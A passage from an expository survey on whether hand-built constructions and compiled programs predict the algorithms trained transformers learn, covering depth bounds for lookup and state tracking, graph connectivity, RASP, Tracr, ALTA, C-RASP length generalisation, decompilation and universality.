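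- **Order.** A gradient step on a batch of examples doesn't depend on their order, but the model's predictions do. They also varied more with order than the results of fine-tuning on the examples one at a time. This rules out exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but not a rough approximation to it.
- **Outputs.** Fine-tuning the model on the same examples gave different probabilities for the next word, and usually lower accuracy. But if the model runs gradient descent internally, it may be adjusting a small implicit model, and nobody knows which weights would contain it. Shen and colleagues could test only a few plausible candidates.

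They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) also describes the question as debated. *Context Collapse* (2026) presents gradient descent and Bayesian inference as the two main theoretical views. In the Bayesian view, the model infers the task from the examples and its prior expectations. The two views agree in the single-layer case, because training pushes the layer's output toward the Bayesian answer and one gradient step is the closest the layer can get.

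The weights that minimize the loss thus predict both the algorithm and the weights that a single linear-attention layer learns, up to a change of scale. For deeper linear networks, GD++ describes the update well, but researchers proposed it after seeing what training produced. Neither construction predicts how the 12-layer softmax transformer improves so much with each layer.

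## Tracking state and following chains: how many layers are needed

Some tasks require a long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the steps in a long chain, so it can't do one step per layer. Theorists have worked out how many layers are enough for several of these tasks, and researchers have tested those numbers by training networks of different depths.

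### Doubling

Most of the constructions rely on doubling. Suppose nine items, numbered 0 to 8, form a chain of eight links. Each item has a pointer to the next one, and item 0 has to find the end. In each round, every item looks up the item it points to and copies that item's pointer. All the pointers then reach twice as far as before:

| Round | Item 0 copies the pointer of | Item 0 now points to |
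|---|---|---|
| 1 | item 1 | item 2 |
| 2 | item 2 | item 4 |
| 3 | item 4 | item 8 |

A chain of k links takes log₂ k rounds, rounded up, so 1,000 links take 10 rounds. This method does extra work because every item updates its pointer in every round, including items that item 0 never uses.

Doubling also works for a sequence of operations, as long as the result doesn't depend on how they are grouped. Eight operations combine into four pairs, then two groups of four, then one group of eight. One attention layer can carry out one round of combining, because all positions can read from any earlier position at the same time.

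### One lookup takes two layers

The shortest chain of this kind occurs when a language model continues a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the model predicts B. Researchers call the attention head that does this an induction head. Several works, including *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), give an explicit construction. The usual version has two layers. In the first, each position copies the token before it. In the second, the current position attends to an earlier position whose copied token matches the current token, and reads the token there.

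Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that one small layer can't do this. They imagine that Alice has a list of bits and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice writes her bits in a row, and Bob puts a "?" before the one he wants and a 0 before each of the others. The sequence ends with another "?", so the correct continuation is the bit Bob wants.

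In a single attention layer, the last position receives a weighted average over all the tokens. Alice's bits affect this average only through two totals for each head, the sum of their weights and the weighted sum of their values. If Alice sends Bob these totals, he can do the remaining computation himself and recover any bit in her list, so her message must be at least as long as the list. The product of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the bits of precision must therefore grow in proportion to the input length. Two layers can do the task with one head each, a constant embedding dimension, and precision that grows only logarithmically with the input length. This is possible because the first layer attaches Bob's symbols to Alice's bits before any head adds the bits up.

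Trained networks do use both layers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes two-layer transformers whose loss dropped suddenly as the induction circuit formed, and whose accuracy reached 99.99%. Removing the first layer's direct effect on the output, but not its effect on the second layer, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, this direct effect had reduced the loss.

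The best construction found so far isn't always the shallowest possible. Earlier work showed that three layers with one head each are enough when the prediction depends on the last several tokens instead of one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough.

### Several lookups in a row

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, extend the task to k lookups, or hops. In the sequence

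b a e b c a b e b d e a

the last token is a. The most recent earlier a is followed by b, so the one-hop answer is b. The most recent b before that one is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c.

Their construction has one head per layer and

⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. One hop takes two layers, as before, and every doubling of k adds one more. Eight hops take five layers.

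They then trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens, drawn from an alphabet of four, with up to 16 hops. The four-layer network did well on up to 4 hops, the five-layer network on up to 8, and the six-layer network on up to 16. These results match the formula at each power of 2, although by the formula five layers would be enough for up to 15 hops. The logarithmic pattern also held in wider networks.

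The attention patterns also resembled the construction. Positions in the trained networks attended closely to the places that a given number of hops would reach, which are the intermediate results used in doubling. This is good evidence that the networks use doubling, but by itself it doesn't show that later layers depend on those results.

Other architectures can't use this method. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network, which reads the sequence in order and carries a limited memory forward, needs either k layers or a much larger memory. A one-layer transformer that writes down intermediate steps needs at least k tokens to do so, unless it is very large.

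### Limits that rest on conjectures

Unlike the proof that one layer can't do a single lookup, the proofs for deeper networks depend on unproved assumptions. For multi-hop lookup, Sanford and colleagues show that a network of computers, each with limited memory, can imitate a transformer using a constant number of rounds of messages per layer. They then assume the "one-versus-two-cycle" conjecture, which says that such computers need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell a single ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2. If the conjecture is true, a transformer of moderate width needs a number of layers proportional to log k to follow k hops.

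This limit applies when k grows as a power of the input length, and it leaves out a constant factor. The prediction that eight hops would take five layers, rather than four or ten, came from the construction and couldn't have been derived from this limit.

A second conjecture, that TC0 is smaller than NC1, would limit how well transformers can track a changing state. NC1 is the class of functions that circuits of two-input gates can compute with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. A constant-depth transformer of reasonable size and precision can compute only functions in TC0, so if the conjecture is true, some state-tracking tasks need more layers as the input gets longer.

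Neither conjecture appears among the theory results that OpenAI's models had produced by October 2026, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). But Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing and widely used assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time. If the two conjectures about depth were also refuted, the constructions would still work, but they might no longer be close to the shallowest possible.

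### Shortcuts to automata

An automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. For example, an automaton that computes parity has two states, and each 1 switches the state while each 0 leaves it alone. The obvious way to follow an automaton through T inputs takes T steps. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T.

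The general shortcut treats each input as a rule that gives the next state for every possible current state. The state after input 50 depends on all the earlier inputs, but a network can compute the combined effect of inputs 49 and 50 on each possible state without processing the first 48. Combining rules in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes a number of layers proportional to log T for any automaton, where T is the number of inputs.

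Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. Liu and colleagues prove that a constant number of layers is enough for "solvable" automata, which can be broken down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. The smallest permutation task outside this class is tracking five objects as someone shuffles them. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no constant number of layers is enough for this task. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks state-tracking tasks more finely. Its easiest class covers values that never change once written, followed by values that inputs can overwrite, then solvable tasks, and then all finite state tracking.

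A constant depth can still be large. For an automaton with q states, the general bound for the solvable case is proportional to q² log q. With four states and base-2 logarithms, that is 32 before any constant factor, while doubling over 100 inputs takes 7 rounds. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a constant-depth solution at that length, though some automata have much shallower ones. One layer is enough for parity if its feed-forward network can grow with the input. Two layers are enough to track a position on a line with a wall at each end if the network can also take maximums.

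Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. More complex automata needed deeper networks, as the theory suggests. The results show that gradient descent can find accurate shallow solutions, but training was unstable, so it may not find them reliably.

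There is less evidence about which shortcuts the networks learned. In the task with two walls, some attention heads picked out the most recent time the position had reached a wall, as the two-layer construction does. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks generally match the constructions.

The networks' mistakes fit one of the constructions, in which a transformer computes parity by counting the ones and then deciding whether the count is odd. The second step may fail on counts that were rare in training, and the transformer's accuracy did fall when the proportion of ones changed and when the sequences were longer. A recurrent network, which only has to update one bit at a time, stayed perfect on both tests, as did a transformer that learned to write down each state and attend mainly to recent tokens.

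### Two ways to track a shuffle

To look more closely at the algorithm, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to report the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on text. The order of the shuffles matters. Swapping the first two objects in ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB. But the shuffles can be grouped in any way, so doubling can combine all 100 in seven rounds.

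They considered four algorithms and worked out what each would look like inside a network:

- **Sequential:** each layer applies one more shuffle.
- **Parallel:** a constant number of layers finds the answer for any length. Such a method is known for three objects but not for five.
- **Associative:** each layer combines neighbouring groups of shuffles, so the groups double in length.
- **Parity-associative:** early layers work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. This rules out half the possible orders, and later layers find the right one among the rest by doubling.

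In their main test, they changed the first shuffle in a sequence, which changed the model's answer. They then restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to some later one, to see whether the original answer returned. The stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, as expected if a model uses doubling, because information about the first shuffle would then move twice as far with each layer. In some models, as the parity-associative algorithm implies, restoring part of the sequence brought back information about the final order but not about whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

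Every model with a clear pattern matched one of the two doubling algorithms. The associative algorithm closely resembles the construction of Liu and colleagues. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative one. Results from linear readouts were consistent with the restoration tests. In parity-associative models, the readouts could recover the parity of the swaps from fairly early layers, and some early attention heads focused on shuffles made of an odd number of swaps. The tests can rule out algorithms but can't prove that a network follows one exactly.

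For three objects, a constant-depth method exists that tracks the parity of the swaps and a count modulo 3, but the models didn't learn it. The parity-associative models learned the parity part and used doubling for the rest. The method whose depth grows most slowly therefore predicted the learned algorithm poorly.

Which algorithm a model learned depended partly on chance. Changing only the order of the training data could switch it. Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size:

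| Model and earlier training | Algorithm learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, with or without text training | About half of each |
| Pythia, trained on text | Mostly associative |
| Pythia, random starting weights | Mostly parity-associative |
| Random starting weights, then predicting tokens grouped by topic | Always associative |
| Either model, trained first on parity alone | Parity-associative |

Training first on parity switched even Pythia models already trained on text away from the associative algorithm, which they otherwise tended to learn. Training first to predict random tokens made no difference, so extra training alone doesn't explain these effects.

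Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did. The latter still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong, which suggests that the later part of their algorithm failed first.

These models learned parity over 100 shuffles, while Chiang and Cholak's transformers never learned it for whole strings. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues supplied the correct order after every shuffle, so a model could learn short sequences first and build on them.

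### Connected graphs

Two nodes in a graph are connected if a path of links joins them. The distance between them is the number of links on the shortest such path, and the diameter here is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can find all connected pairs if the diameter is at most 3^L, so two layers are enough for a diameter of 9 and three for a diameter of 27.

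The reach triples with each layer because attention multiplies three copies of its input, two to get the scores and a third to get the output. Let A be the matrix with a 1 on the diagonal and wherever two nodes share a link, and 0 elsewhere. An entry of Aʳ is positive exactly when a path of at most r links joins the two nodes. One layer can turn A into A³, and the next can turn A³ into A⁹.

Ye and colleagues also prove that if no weights are negative, a network with L layers fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. This bound has no unspecified constant factor and doesn't depend on a conjecture, but it covers only the simplified architecture. In experiments without the restriction on weights, two-layer networks were reliable up to a distance of 9 and three-layer networks up to 27, and both were unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

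But having enough layers didn't ensure that a network learned the general algorithm. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. When they tested it on graphs made of two separate 10-node chains, it got almost none of them entirely right, even though connected nodes were never more than 9 links apart. The network was relying on the heuristic that nodes with many links are connected, which is usually true in a random graph but not when the nodes belong to two separate clusters.

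Their analysis of the simplified network explains why. Under natural symmetry assumptions, its weights split into one part that multiplies matrices and another that counts links. Training strengthens the second part when a connected pair is too far apart for the first. Disconnected graphs weaken the second part, because counting links predicts connections that don't exist. The link-counting heuristic should therefore fade when most training graphs are within the network's reach.

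The researchers tested this by removing every graph with a diameter above the limit. The multiplying part then accounted for nearly all of the squared size of the simplified network's weights, and a standard two-layer transformer succeeded on the separate chains. Keeping a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

The training data still matters when a network has enough layers. Nodes in a 20-node graph are at most 19 links apart, which is within reach of a three-layer network, yet Ye and colleagues report that deeper standard transformers also failed to generalise. They found that training needs some graphs near the limit of the network's reach and few beyond it. A one-layer network, which can reach three links, failed on longer chains if its training graphs had a diameter of at most 2.

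### Composing a sequence of group elements

A group is a set of reversible operations that can be combined in sequence, such as shuffles or additions modulo n. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, compare three kinds of network that have to combine k elements of a group. The table works out their constructions for adding k numbers modulo 10:

| Numbers to add | Neurons with one hidden layer | Neurons in a deep network | Hidden layers in the deep network | Steps for a recurrent network |
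|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 200 | 90 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 5,760 | 210 | 3 | 7 |
| 16 | 2,785,280 | 450 | 4 | 15 |

The deep network combines neighbouring pairs, as in doubling. The recurrent network uses the same 30 neurons at every step. A single hidden layer has to combine all k elements at once, which requires a product of k numbers. Its neurons only raise sums to a power, so it has to build the product from many sums with different signs. For two numbers,

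xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

There are 2ᵏ sign patterns for k numbers. Marchetti and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general for this kind of network. In 2,205 training runs on modular addition, the width needed for a near-perfect fit grew roughly as the formula predicts, though somewhat narrower networks often learned good partial solutions.

How large a network must be depends on its neurons' activation function as well as its depth. Huang and Li's construction for modular addition needs only two sine neurons, no matter how many numbers it adds.

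Training provides much less evidence for the deeper networks. In trained recurrent networks, the weights that carry information from one step to the next split into nearly separate blocks, as in the construction. Marchetti and colleagues call this partial evidence, and they don't show that gradient descent finds the deep network's solution.

### When depth predicts the algorithm

Depth predicts what networks learn here better than the number of gates did for parity, probably because gradient descent can't add layers. A network that is too shallow for the general solution can't learn it, whatever data it is trained on. With barely enough layers, few algorithms may be possible, so a network that succeeds is likely to use something close to the known construction. The clearest example is multi-hop lookup, where the construction predicted both the depth at which networks succeeded and the intermediate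 results in their attention patterns.

When a model has more layers than it needs, depth is a much weaker guide to which circuit it will learn, because the loss does not reward using fewer layers. Models tracking three objects used doubling even though a constant-depth method exists, and half of the GPT-2 models added a parity step that was not in any of the constructions. In the graph experiments, depth determined how far the general algorithm could reach, but whether the network learned that algorithm depended on the training data.

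## Programs compiled into transformer weights

Writing a transformer's weights by hand is slow, and each construction so far covers one task or a small family of tasks. A compiler, which turns programs into weights, can produce constructions for many tasks. With a compiler, "optimal" could also mean the shortest program that performs the task.

*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) gives a recipe that turns essentially any circuit into a ReLU network with about as many neurons as the circuit has gates. The fact that a program can be compiled into weights is therefore little evidence of what training produces, and the compiled program is only a candidate for what a trained network might do.

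### A language that matches the architecture

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Every variable holds one value per position. Elementwise operations change each position's value separately, as a feed-forward layer does. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, which gives an attention pattern. `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions, and `selector_width` counts the marked positions. Programs can't contain loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

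Two lines are enough to count how often each token occurs:

`same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)`

`hist = selector_width(same)`

On the input "aab", the program outputs 2, 2, 1, the number of times each token appears in the sequence. An attention head averages instead of counting, so the compiled version adds a marker at the start of the sequence that every position also attends to. A position that selects w matching tokens gives the marker a share x = 1/(1 + w) of its attention. The feed-forward layer then computes w as 1/x − 1.

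| Token | Positions selected | Attention on the marker | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| a | 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The whole program fits into one layer with one head. Without the marker it needs a second head.

### Predicting layers and heads

The dependencies between a program's operations determine how many layers and heads it needs. These numbers are only upper bounds for the task, because another program may need fewer. Weiss and colleagues trained four transformers of the predicted size on each of eight tasks. The best transformer for each task exceeded 99.5% accuracy, except on listing tokens by frequency, where it reached 96%.

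They then trained smaller transformers to test whether the predicted size was also necessary. The table gives average test accuracy in percent. In the "double histogram" task, the model must output, for each token, the number of distinct tokens that occur as often as that token does.

| Task | Predicted layers, heads | Predicted size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads | One head fewer |
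|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 2, 1 | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 | |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
| List by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Brackets, one type | 2, 1 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 | |
| Brackets, two types | 3, 1 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 | |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 | |
| Histogram, no marker | 1, 2 | 99.9 | | | 91.9 |

The prediction was good for reversal and the double histogram, much looser for brackets, and wrong for sorting. The RASP sorting program works for any alphabet, but the test used a limited one. With a limited alphabet, a single head that attends evenly to the whole input can count how often each token occurs, and each position can work out its output from the counts. The one-layer networks appear to have learned this method.

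The learned attention patterns matched the program's for histograms with a marker, partly matched for reversal, and did not match for the other six tasks. In reversal, the second layer attended to the mirror-image position, as the program does, but the first layer seemed to find the length of the input in another way. Transformers learned patterns similar to the programs' on three of the harder tasks, with over 99% accuracy, but only when Weiss and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded those patterns.

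### What compiled weights look like

RASP's compiler produces only the layout of layers and heads. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that produces the weights. It builds a graph of the program's operations, works out which values each variable can take, and translates each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward block. It then assigns these components to layers and assembles the weight matrices.

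One compiled program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A feed-forward layer writes 1 wherever the token is "x", and an attention head averages these values over the current and earlier positions. The compiled model uses 14 numbers per position, 12 to encode the input and two to hold the program's variables. Its first attention layer and last feed-forward layer do nothing, and are included only because the architecture alternates attention and feed-forward layers.

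Trained networks rarely look like the transformers that Tracr compiles. Tracr reserves separate orthogonal directions for every variable in every layer, even where the program no longer needs that variable. A variable with 50 possible values usually takes up 50 dimensions. Feed-forward layers act as lookup tables, attention is almost all-or-nothing, and there is no layer normalisation. No features are in superposition, so the models are larger than they need to be. The weights differ enough from trained ones that *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) translates compiled transformers into versions whose weights are distributed like those of models trained by gradient descent.

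To test how training compresses such a model, Lindner and colleagues froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix to map the activations into fewer dimensions. The loss penalized both wrong outputs and differences from the original model after every layer. The "x" counter worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8 dimensions, the matrix mostly gave the important variables their own dimensions, dropped the inputs for letters other than "x", and stored the position numbers in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues had found the same behaviour in much simpler networks.

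A compressed version of a compiled sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original (1 would mean the same direction). The original model stored each token's target position as a one in a row of zeros, while the compressed model apparently stored it as a single number. Training kept the broad steps of the algorithm but changed how the model represented a variable, even though the compiled weights were frozen and the loss penalised the change.

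### Why training misses a program that compiles

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a second language and compiler to study this gap. ALTA reuses the same weights in every layer, which allows loops, and describes the feed-forward layer as a list of rules, such as "if the previous position is finished and its parity is 1, flip this position's parity". Only the combinations of variable values listed in the rules take up neurons. A program for SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, needs fewer than 2,000 hidden neurons, although its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values.

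Shaw and colleagues' explanation depends on whether the program is minimal for its training set, meaning that deleting any rule, or any condition within a rule, would change some result on that set. For example, the counting method for parity has one rule for each possible count. If no training string has more than 20 ones, the rule for 21 doesn't affect the training loss, and a penalty on large weights favours removing it. They prove that the compiled feed-forward weights are a strict local optimum, in the sense that changing any single weight raises the loss, if and only if the program is minimal. The theorem assumes that training supervises every intermediate step, and it doesn't guarantee that training reaches the optimum.

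They compared three parity programs, using training strings of up to 20 bits and test strings of 21 to 40. All three were perfect when compiled in full. Their minimal versions behaved differently:

| Program | Minimal version on longer strings |
|---|---|
| Bit by bit, using absolute positions | Fails, because the new positions have no encoding |
| Bit by bit, using relative positions | Succeeds at every length |
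| Count the ones, then look up the parity | Succeeds only if the number of ones occurred in training |

When the researchers trained the feed-forward weights to reproduce each program's intermediate steps, the networks succeeded and failed in the same places as the minimal versions. So the training set explains why training can lose part of a program even with full supervision.

Compiling a program into a transformer's weights doesn't explain which program ordinary training produces. Transformers trained only on inputs and answers behaved like the counting program, making the same errors on unfamiliar counts that Liu and colleagues had seen. In its minimal form, the relative-position program has 7 rules and the counting program has 31, so a preference for fewer rules would have wrongly predicted the relative-position program. The counting program needs only one layer, while the relative-position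 program needs about one per bit. On SCAN, ordinary training also failed to find the long sequential program, even with 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers. Both results fit a preference for algorithms with few sequential steps, but they cover only two tasks, and the evidence comes from the networks' answers rather than their activations.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) predicted in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that if a short program solves a task at every input length, a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones. Researchers can test for this ability, called length generalisation, without looking inside the network, and it is a useful sign that the network has learned a general rule.

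Plain RASP is too permissive for this purpose. It allows any elementwise function, so a program can compute parity just by counting the ones and testing whether the count is odd. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined RASP-L, which limits variables to 8-bit integers. Its programs can compare positions or move to a neighbouring one, but can't do other arithmetic with them, because no single set of position encodings supports operations such as halving a position at every input length. The conjecture also requires the training data to rule out any shorter program that would fail on longer inputs.

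| Task | Short RASP-L program known | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained up to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent token | Yes | Trained up to length 10, median accuracy 50% at 60 |
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes | Trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | Yes | Trained up to length 35 or more, strong at 50 |
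| Copy a string of two repeated tokens | No | Failed |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

Earlier work had already shown some of these results, so the better evidence comes from changing the tasks. Zhou and colleagues labelled the digits in addition problems, so that a network could find matching digits by label, and wrote the answer with its lowest digit first. The program for this format is much shorter, because the last digit written helps to determine the next carry. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits solved 50-digit problems, even when a carry ran through the whole number. Networks that wrote the highest digit first failed on such problems until the researchers trained them on a balanced mix of long and short carries. Networks also generalised to longer parity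 problems when they wrote running parities in a scratchpad. But a scratchpad for finding the most frequent token made the results worse. That scratchpad looks natural to a person, but it has no short RASP-L program.

Another experiment compared two measures of simplicity, polynomial degree and RASP-L program length. A transformer was trained to compute the AND of 20 bits on data in which the last five bits were always 1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits this data ignores those five bits, while the one-line RASP-L program checks all 20 for a 0. The trained transformer was right on every test input, including those with a 0 among the last five bits.

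Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the learned weights resemble compiled ones. Their conjecture also doesn't predict how far a network will generalise, and a task that seems to have no short program may have one that nobody has found. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether having a short program makes a task easier to learn. It argues that a large transformer with random weights is likely to mix many computations chaotically at first, so a short program need not be easy to reach. It also predicts that some ordinary transformer can learn to compute the parity of a whole string, for which RASP-L has no short program.

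### Programs that only count

Later work replaces "short" with a precise class of programs. A program in C-RASP can check which token is at a position, count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and compare counts, and combine the results with logical operations. For example, a string of brackets is balanced if it has as many closing as opening brackets and the number of positions where closing brackets outnumber opening brackets so far is 0. The second condition nests one count inside another, so the program has depth two.

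*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that transformers generalise to longer inputs on every task with a C-RASP program, including programs that use certain simple position information. Parity and checking whether the last letter other than "e" is a "b" are both outside this class. The proof assumes an idealised learner, which *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains as the assumption that transformers trained on increasing lengths converge to the same underlying algorithm. Experiments are needed to test whether gradient descent behaves like this.

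*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a C-RASP program exists for any regular language, meaning a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. Researchers therefore no longer have to search for a program without knowing whether there is one. The algorithm shows that only one of two very similar languages has a program, where one consists of strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and the other of strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters performed very differently on these two languages when tested on strings of up to 150. Across a wide range of regular languages, whether a language has a C-RASP program predicted the results better than earlier classifications did.

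The theory is weaker on how much training is enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute how long the training inputs have to be, either for C-RASP in general or for transformers with two or more layers. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives a computable bound for two restricted kinds of program, but the number of training examples grows exponentially with the size of the smallest program. This growth does not fit well with the fact that many transformers succeed on small samples.

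### Nested counts and layers

C-RASP also gives a precise prediction about depth. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that programs of depth k can do exactly what k-layer transformers can do if the transformers round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. It also proves that each increase in depth makes more tasks possible. Unlike the depth limits for multi-hop lookup, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, and it requires one set of weights to work at every input length.

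Their test uses strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as "aabbba", which has three blocks. The number of blocks is known, and the network must output at each position whether the last block has begun. For three blocks, one count is enough, because the last block has begun if the current letter is "a" and at least one "b" has occurred. For four blocks, the last block has begun if the current letter is "b" and an "a" has occurred after a "b". Checking this takes a count inside a count, because totals alone don't show the order of the letters. In general, k layers are enough for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3.

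The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 10 layers on strings of 201 to 250 letters. An answer counted as correct only if it was right at every position. The table shows accuracy in percent on either side of the predicted boundary:

| Blocks | Predicted layers | One layer fewer | Predicted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 51 | 100 |
| 6 | 4 | 37 | 100 |
| 7 | 5 | 49 | 100 |
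| 8 | 6 | 75 | 95 |
| 9 | 7 | 66 | 95 |
| 10 | 8 | 77 | 96 |
| 11 | 9 | 31 | 96 |
| 12 | 10 | 27 | 62 |

This is one of the closest matches between a depth theorem and trained networks, although the networks had no position encodings and the theorem's precision rule differs from ordinary arithmetic. Ten layers are enough in theory, so the failure at 12 blocks comes from training rather than from too little depth.

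Program size is a weaker predictor of width. The construction in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) needs twice as many dimensions as the program has variables, plus a constant. The paper notes that using nearly orthogonal directions, as in superposition, might require fewer dimensions.

### Translating trained transformers into programs

None of these tests shows that a network which generalises runs a short program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, look for the programs directly. They first rewrite a trained transformer as an equivalent program in their own dialect of RASP, assuming that a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation. This program can be very large, because it has a variable for every path through the layers. They then remove every part that the network does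 not need, and replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple named operations where possible. They count a translation as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it gives the same answers as the network at every position that was scored in training.

The models were small, with up to four layers, and trained on inputs of at most 50 tokens. The table counts tasks:

| | Generalised to longer inputs | Program recovered | Did not generalise | Program recovered |
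|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Researchers recovered a program for 17 of the 22 tasks on which a model generalised, and for none of the six on which models failed to generalise. For finding the most frequent character, pruning reduced the exact translation of a four-layer model from 16,201,616 lines to three. It reduced a one-layer model's translation from 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program. Both models average the tokens seen so far and choose the most common, so the size of the network was a poor indicator of the size of the algorithm it had learned.

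Several recovered programs match earlier proposals. The model that copied strings that had no repeats used an induction head, as Zhou and colleagues had suggested. A model for brackets nested up to four deep compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, much as a C-RASP program would. It allowed an opening bracket if fewer than four were open, a closing bracket if at least one was open, and the end of the string if the counts were equal. Models for depths 2 and 12 used more complicated variants that weighted opening and closing brackets unequally.

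To sort numbers, the trained model repeatedly looked for the smallest number larger than its last output. Tracr's example program instead counts, for each token, how many tokens are no larger, and moves the token to that position. The difference is natural because the trained model produced its answer one token at a time, while the compiled model produces all positions at once. A prediction of the learned circuit therefore has to specify the output format as well as the task.

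Pruning removes parts of the actual network, so these results are better evidence about the algorithm than accuracy on long inputs. A program with few lines can still be complex, since one line may contain a large learned matrix or an unexplained function. Failure to recover a program is also hard to interpret. Recovery failed for the model for brackets nested up to three deep because the assumption about layer normalisation didn't hold, and this assumption tends to hold for models that generalise. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model reduces to a simple program, though parts of one might.

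The existence of a C-RASP program predicts fairly well whether a small transformer learns a rule that works at new lengths, and the program's depth predicts how many layers the transformer needs. The algorithms recovered from trained transformers are often ones a theorist would have written. Tracr's compiled weights are a worse guide to learned weights, because Tracr keeps variables in separate directions for the compiler's convenience and ordinary training doesn't favor this separation.

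## Do separately trained networks converge on the same features?

A construction can predict trained weights only if universality holds, meaning that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of this hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in every network trained in a similar way. Under weak universality, networks follow common principles, but each implements them with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features.

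Neither version implies that the shared solution is optimal. Networks can converge on the same solution because they have the same training data or method, and they can then have the same flaws. For example, networks that all learn the link-counting heuristic from random graphs will all fail on the same long chains.

Networks can also perform equally well using different features. In modular addition with n = 113, Nanda and colleagues' transformer used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Doubling each frequency, and replacing any result k above 56 with 113 − k, gives 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9. These frequencies produce the same set of scores but assign them to different wrong answers, so the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer is the same. Multiplying by other numbers gives 56 such sets in all, including the original. If one set is optimal, they all are, so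 two optimal networks may share no frequencies.

### Composing two permutations

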